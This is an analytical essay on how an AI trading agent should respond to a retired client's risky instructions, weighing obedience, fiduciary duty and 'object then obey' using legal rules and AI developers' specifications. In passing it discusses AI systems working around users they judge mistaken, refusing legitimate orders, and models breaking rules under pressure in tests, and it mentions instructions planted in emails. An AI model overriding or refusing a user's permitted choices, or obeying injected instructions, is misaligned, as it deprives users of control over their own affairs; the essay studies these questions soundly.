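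The main argument for obedience is that the user often knows things the agent doesn't. The retired client who orders $150,000 of the tripling fund may have $3 million in a bank account the agent can't see. In that case the agent should place the order, and a protective agent might not. Obedience also makes the agent predictable. If an agent might buy only half of what she ordered because it calculates that half would be wiser, she can't rely on it to carry out sensible orders either.

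Training an AI system to pursue people's long-term good also raises a safety concern, because the system has a reason to work around people when it judges them mistaken, and that judgment may be wrong. A system that only follows current instructions has less reason to do this.

But obeying instructions serves the user only if the instructions are good. Benthall and Shekman point out that instructions never fully describe what a complex system will do, and that the system's design can manipulate the user into giving them. Software trained to maximise clicks can learn to show screens that get people's uninformed consent, even if no designer intended it. Similarly, a trading app that learned which prompts lead customers to trade would be carrying out instructions it had helped to produce.

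### The agent as a fiduciary

Benthall and Shekman use "Fiduciary AI" to mean a system that upholds the duties its operator owes, so the operator remains the fiduciary. They illustrate the best-interests model with an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. A broker can't copy this exactly, because the price of the tripling fund may have moved by the time the client regrets buying it. A trading agent therefore has to catch mistakes before it places the order.

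In their procedure, designers first identify the context and the people the system serves. Designers then assess those people's best interests, combine those interests if there are several people, and only afterwards check the system for loyalty and care. Even when a user consents, the designer must try to make sure that consenting is in the user's interests.

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, worry more about companies' conflicts of interest than about users' mistakes. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that it minimises and discloses such conflicts and puts the user first. In their view, designers should remove clear conflicts, display any that remain where the user will notice them, and show the user what the system is trying to optimise. They suggest that AI could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, because it presumably has no salary or pride of its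 own, but they want these criteria because the company behind it does have interests.

Automated financial advice still has conflicts of interest. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, describe platforms that favour their own funds, earn money from order routing, or design sign-up questions to sell premium services. The paper lists fiduciary duty as one of five principles for AI financial planning, alongside auditability and technical robustness.

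Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer of an AI assistant owes the user duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. These duties arise when the developer designs the assistant to appear to act for the user and to invite her reliance, even if the terms of service disclaim that role. Lange thinks they would apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone had used for months and entrusted with personal details. If several companies control the system, each owes the duties that go with its share of the control. This is an ethical argument that draws on legal doctrine, and a court might give the disclaimers more weight.

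A fiduciary agent also needs to know what the user's interests are. Benthall and Shekman ask how many people can judge another person's best interest, "or even their own". Software can try to infer goals from behaviour, but many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and people may want a fiduciary precisely because they don't act in their own interest. If the retired client has bought leveraged funds before, she may enjoy risk or may have misunderstood the funds. The loyal system that Aguirre and colleagues propose would face this problem, since ideally it would learn a user's values from her revealed preferences (those shown by her choices).

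The agent must also decide how much weight to give the client's future needs. Reinforcement learning, a method of training software through rewards, commonly multiplies a reward by a factor β for each year of delay. Bills due in twenty years then count for β²⁰ of what they would count for today, which is about 54 percent if β is 0.97 and 12 percent if β is 0.9. An agent that inferred a β of 0.9 from the client's impatience could justify risking money she will need at 87.

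Benthall and Shekman narrow the designer's task to considering the person's interests in one role, here as an investor, and use legal standards for what a reasonable person in that role would want. Such a standard would probably rule out putting half of a retiree's savings in the tripling fund. It might also rule out an eccentric choice that she had thought through, and the best-interests model is least attractive in such cases.

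### Objecting first, then obeying

Aguirre and colleagues imagine a passenger rushing to hospital who asks the assistant in his self-driving car to go 5 miles an hour above the speed limit. The assistant reminds him that speeding is illegal, and he accepts responsibility. They also suggest that an assistant could ask a user to reflect on a request that seems morally wrong, then wait for further instructions. Canada's procedure for unsuitable orders is similar, but also requires the firm to recommend something better.

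An agent could extend this into a graduated response, carrying out ordinary orders at once, objecting to seriously unsuitable ones, and pausing when it had reason to doubt that the user was making her own decision. If it misjudged the retired client, she could correct it in a sentence, whereas a mistaken refusal would leave her unable to trade and mistaken obedience could cost her years of living expenses. This seems the best of the three approaches, but only for orders specific enough to object to.

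### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" but does not require unquestioning obedience. The assistant may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests, "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". If an instruction seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything costly.

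For longer tasks, OpenAI requires an agreed scope of autonomy, covering what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. Each scope needs a time limit. When it expires, the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new scope. The assistant may not go outside the scope even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. So an agent told to buy $150,000 of the tripling fund couldn't buy $75,000 instead, or hedge the position, without asking.

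These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI updated the document again on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises and the assistant's limits, and some smaller edits, but no changes to the rules on autonomy.

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic dated January 2026, asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". Claude can voice concerns about an instruction but should then respect the user's wishes. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. The retired client's savings are clearly within her own purview, so Claude would probably object frankly and then make the purchase.

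Anthropic also worries that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, it might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. A rule to attach "consult a financial adviser" to every trade could plausibly have the same effect. It would also recreate the warnings that mainly protect firms.

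Both documents limit the user's control by letting the business that deploys a model restrict what it does for customers, so a broker could make its agent stricter than the developer did. The broker could probably also make the agent less loyal to customers. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for AI providers as a goal of their own, but one of its approved examples is a shop's assistant that steers customers towards the shop's products. A broker could presumably give similar instructions about its own funds, subject to securities law.

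Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as intended, and in tests, models have stopped following rules under pressure. Product design can provide a firmer check. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for things. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the user reviews the merchant, items and total, then authorises the payment with a biometric check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Some brokers, by contrast, would let an agent invest the user's savings without asking for approval.

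### Five instructions from the retired client

The responses below are inferences from rules written for human advisers, brokers and banks. They assume that the agent can see the client's account and remembers what she has told it.

| Instruction | Response | Closest professional rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy $150,000 of the tripling fund" | Act, after stating the main risk | The broker's limited duty in *Leib* |
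| The same order, after she has said that she lives off the money | Warn and confirm | Canada's three steps |
| "Double this by June" | Ask, and decline to chase the target | The suitability check for advice and discretion |
| A monthly purchase, after the income behind it has stopped | Pause and ask | The US adviser's duty to monitor |
| "Wire $150,000 to this company today" | Pause and involve a person | FINRA's holds for suspected exploitation |

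If the client gives an exact order and the agent knows nothing about her plans for the money, it should buy the fund. As under *Leib*, it need only explain the risks of this trade, which it can do in a sentence on the price screen. If she replies that she expects triple the index's return over ten years, the agent should correct her before buying. In the EU, the firm taking the order would normally also have to run the appropriateness test. If the agent can see that the order would use half of everything she owns, it should ask what the money is for.

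When the same order puts the client's living costs at risk, it conflicts with a goal she has stated. The agent should then follow the Canadian steps and explain the possible loss in terms of her own bills. If she still wants the tripling fund after hearing the explanation and a suitable alternative, the agent should record her reply and place the order. A Canadian firm could still refuse at that point, but current tests don't show that an agent's judgment is good enough to justify refusing, so by default it should let her decide.

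**"Double this by June."** The client has named a result but not an investment. The agent should ask what the money is for and how much of it she can afford to lose, and tell her the rough odds of doubling it. Since she needs the money to live on, the agent should decline to pick trades that aim to double it. A firm that picked those trades for her would need a reasonable basis for thinking they suited her, and her enthusiasm would not be enough. The agent can still offer a suitable portfolio. If she then asks for the tripling fund, the decision is hers again and the Canadian steps apply.

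Suppose she rented out a room last year and gave the agent a standing instruction to put $1,000 of the rent into a share fund each month. The lodger has now left, so the rent has stopped. Over the next year, the purchases would move $12,000 of her bill money into shares. The agent should hold the next purchase and ask whether she wants to continue. The support for this response is weaker if the agent only executes orders, because the US duty to monitor doesn't bind ordinary brokers. OpenAI's time limits would help by making her renew the instruction periodically. Pausing all her standing instructions could be harmful, though, since another one might sell a little each month to pay her rent or electricity.

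If a client says an investigator has told her to move her money today and keep it secret, the agent should not send it yet. It should explain why the request resembles a known scam and put her in touch with a person at the firm, who can decide whether a legal hold applies and perhaps call her trusted contact. The agent has no authority of its own to freeze her savings. It can only decline to submit the payment while she checks the request, and under *Philipp* an English bank may have to pay promptly if she instructs it directly.

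If the instruction came from an email the agent was reading for the client, the agent should not follow it and should tell her about it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside such messages as information, not commands. No professional duty of obedience applies either, since the client hasn't given the order.

### When there is no order to defer to

The rules on insistent clients assume that the client has chosen a trade. A firm can warn the retired client about the tripling fund, and she can confirm that she wants it. She can also confirm that she wants to double her money, but she hasn't thereby approved the forty options trades an agent might later choose for that purpose, because neither she nor the agent has seen them yet.

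Taking her target literally would be dangerous. Suppose the account starts at *W*, can't fall below zero, and has an expected return of μ by June. If it has a probability *p* of at least doubling, its expected final value is at least 2*Wp*. That value is also *W*(1 + μ), so

*p* ≤ (1 + μ) / 2

With an expected return of 5 percent, no strategy has more than a 52.5 percent chance of doubling her money, and only a bet that ends in exactly double or nothing reaches that limit. An agent that maximised her chance of success would therefore accept a 47.5 percent chance of losing all $150,000, which would cover six years of bills. The tripling fund would be less extreme, but to double her money in the remaining six months, the index would have to rise about 26 percent, even if it rose by the same percentage every day.

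The closest precedent for an AI agent is a manager with discretion, who must judge suitability because the client isn't choosing the investments. One economic theory of fiduciary duties supports this. Benthall and Shekman explain that some legal scholars think these duties fill gaps in a contract with the terms both sides would have agreed to if negotiating every detail had been practical. The instruction "Double this by June" leaves nearly every detail open. Few retirees would knowingly agree to an almost even chance of losing six years of living costs, so an agent shouldn't assume this one has.

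The less specific the instruction, the more the agent should be guided by the user's interests. But it risks replacing her goal with its own idea of a sensible retirement. The agent can reduce this risk by writing the goal up as a short mandate and asking her to approve it. The mandate might allow three broad funds, require a pause if the account falls 10 percent, and expire on 30 June. The agent would still have to check that the mandate suited her, because it would have written the terms itself. In a fast market, the account could also fall by well over 10 percent before the agent could react.

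### Objections to a protective agent

A 67-year-old who has managed her own money for decades may find all this paternalistic and resent software that asks about her electricity bill. But if she gives a specific order, the agent objects once and then obeys, as a frank friend would. If she gives only a broad goal, declining to gamble doesn't override her choice, since she hasn't chosen a gamble. Some paternalism remains in choosing which facts to mention, and an agent could make a warning so frightening that she felt she had no choice. It should tell her the chance of gains as well as losses.

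Users may also ignore the warnings. Aguirre and colleagues complain that privacy notices are now so common that people dismiss them without reading them. OpenAI notes that too many trivial confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically. An agent should therefore save its warnings for serious cases. Suppose a client reads 5 percent of warnings when she gets 100 a year, but 90 percent when she gets four. She reads about the same number either way, but she is far more likely to read the one about the tripling fund when she gets only four.

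A protective agent needs a profile of its user, which could be wrong and will certainly be intrusive. The agent can avoid some errors by asking her about her goals instead of inferring them from old trades, and by letting her see and correct what it has recorded. In tests on risk answers, asking about a change helped much more than guessing. The user should also be able to refuse to be profiled. The agent could then carry out her specific orders after a general warning, but it shouldn't choose investments for her, much as an EU firm may not recommend anything without the information it needs.

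In a fast market, the price can move during even a brief warning. If the index rises 0.5 percent while she reads it, her $150,000 order for the tripling fund will cost about $2,250 more. But the index could just as easily fall, so the delay costs her little on average unless she has unusually good information. Delaying a sale is more dangerous, as with FINRA's holds. The agent should therefore warn her before trades that add risk but let her sell at once, unless the sale looks like part of a fraud.

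Competition is harder to answer, because a client who dislikes one agent can connect another. Aguirre and colleagues expect loyalty to be a selling point, and it may be for people choosing calmly, but a client in a hurry to buy may prefer an agent that never objects. This is a good reason to warn instead of refusing, since a stricter agent can protect fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 clients want an unsuitable trade. If an agent refuses them all and 80 leave to make the trade elsewhere, it protects 20. If it only warns them, 10 might leave and 40 percent of the other 90 might change their minds, which would protect 36.

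A determined client could also run an open model with no protective behaviour on her own computer. Lange leaves open who would owe her a duty in that case. The broker would still receive the order, so a warning from the broker would reach her whichever agent she used, provided that she had to answer it herself.

Finally, a human adviser can lose a licence or be sued for bad advice, while a language model faces neither penalty. Lange replies that the duties belong to the companies that control the model, which can breach them even if no user is harmed. This is persuasive as ethics, but many of these companies deny legal responsibility for their agents' trades. Until a regulator or court decides otherwise, a company can weaken an agent's protective behaviour in an update, and the client may never notice. The lack of a licence is a better argument against letting an agent refuse her orders or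 manage her savings on its own than against letting it warn her. A warning leaves the decision with her, and the firm can keep a record of the warning for anyone who later has to judge its quality.
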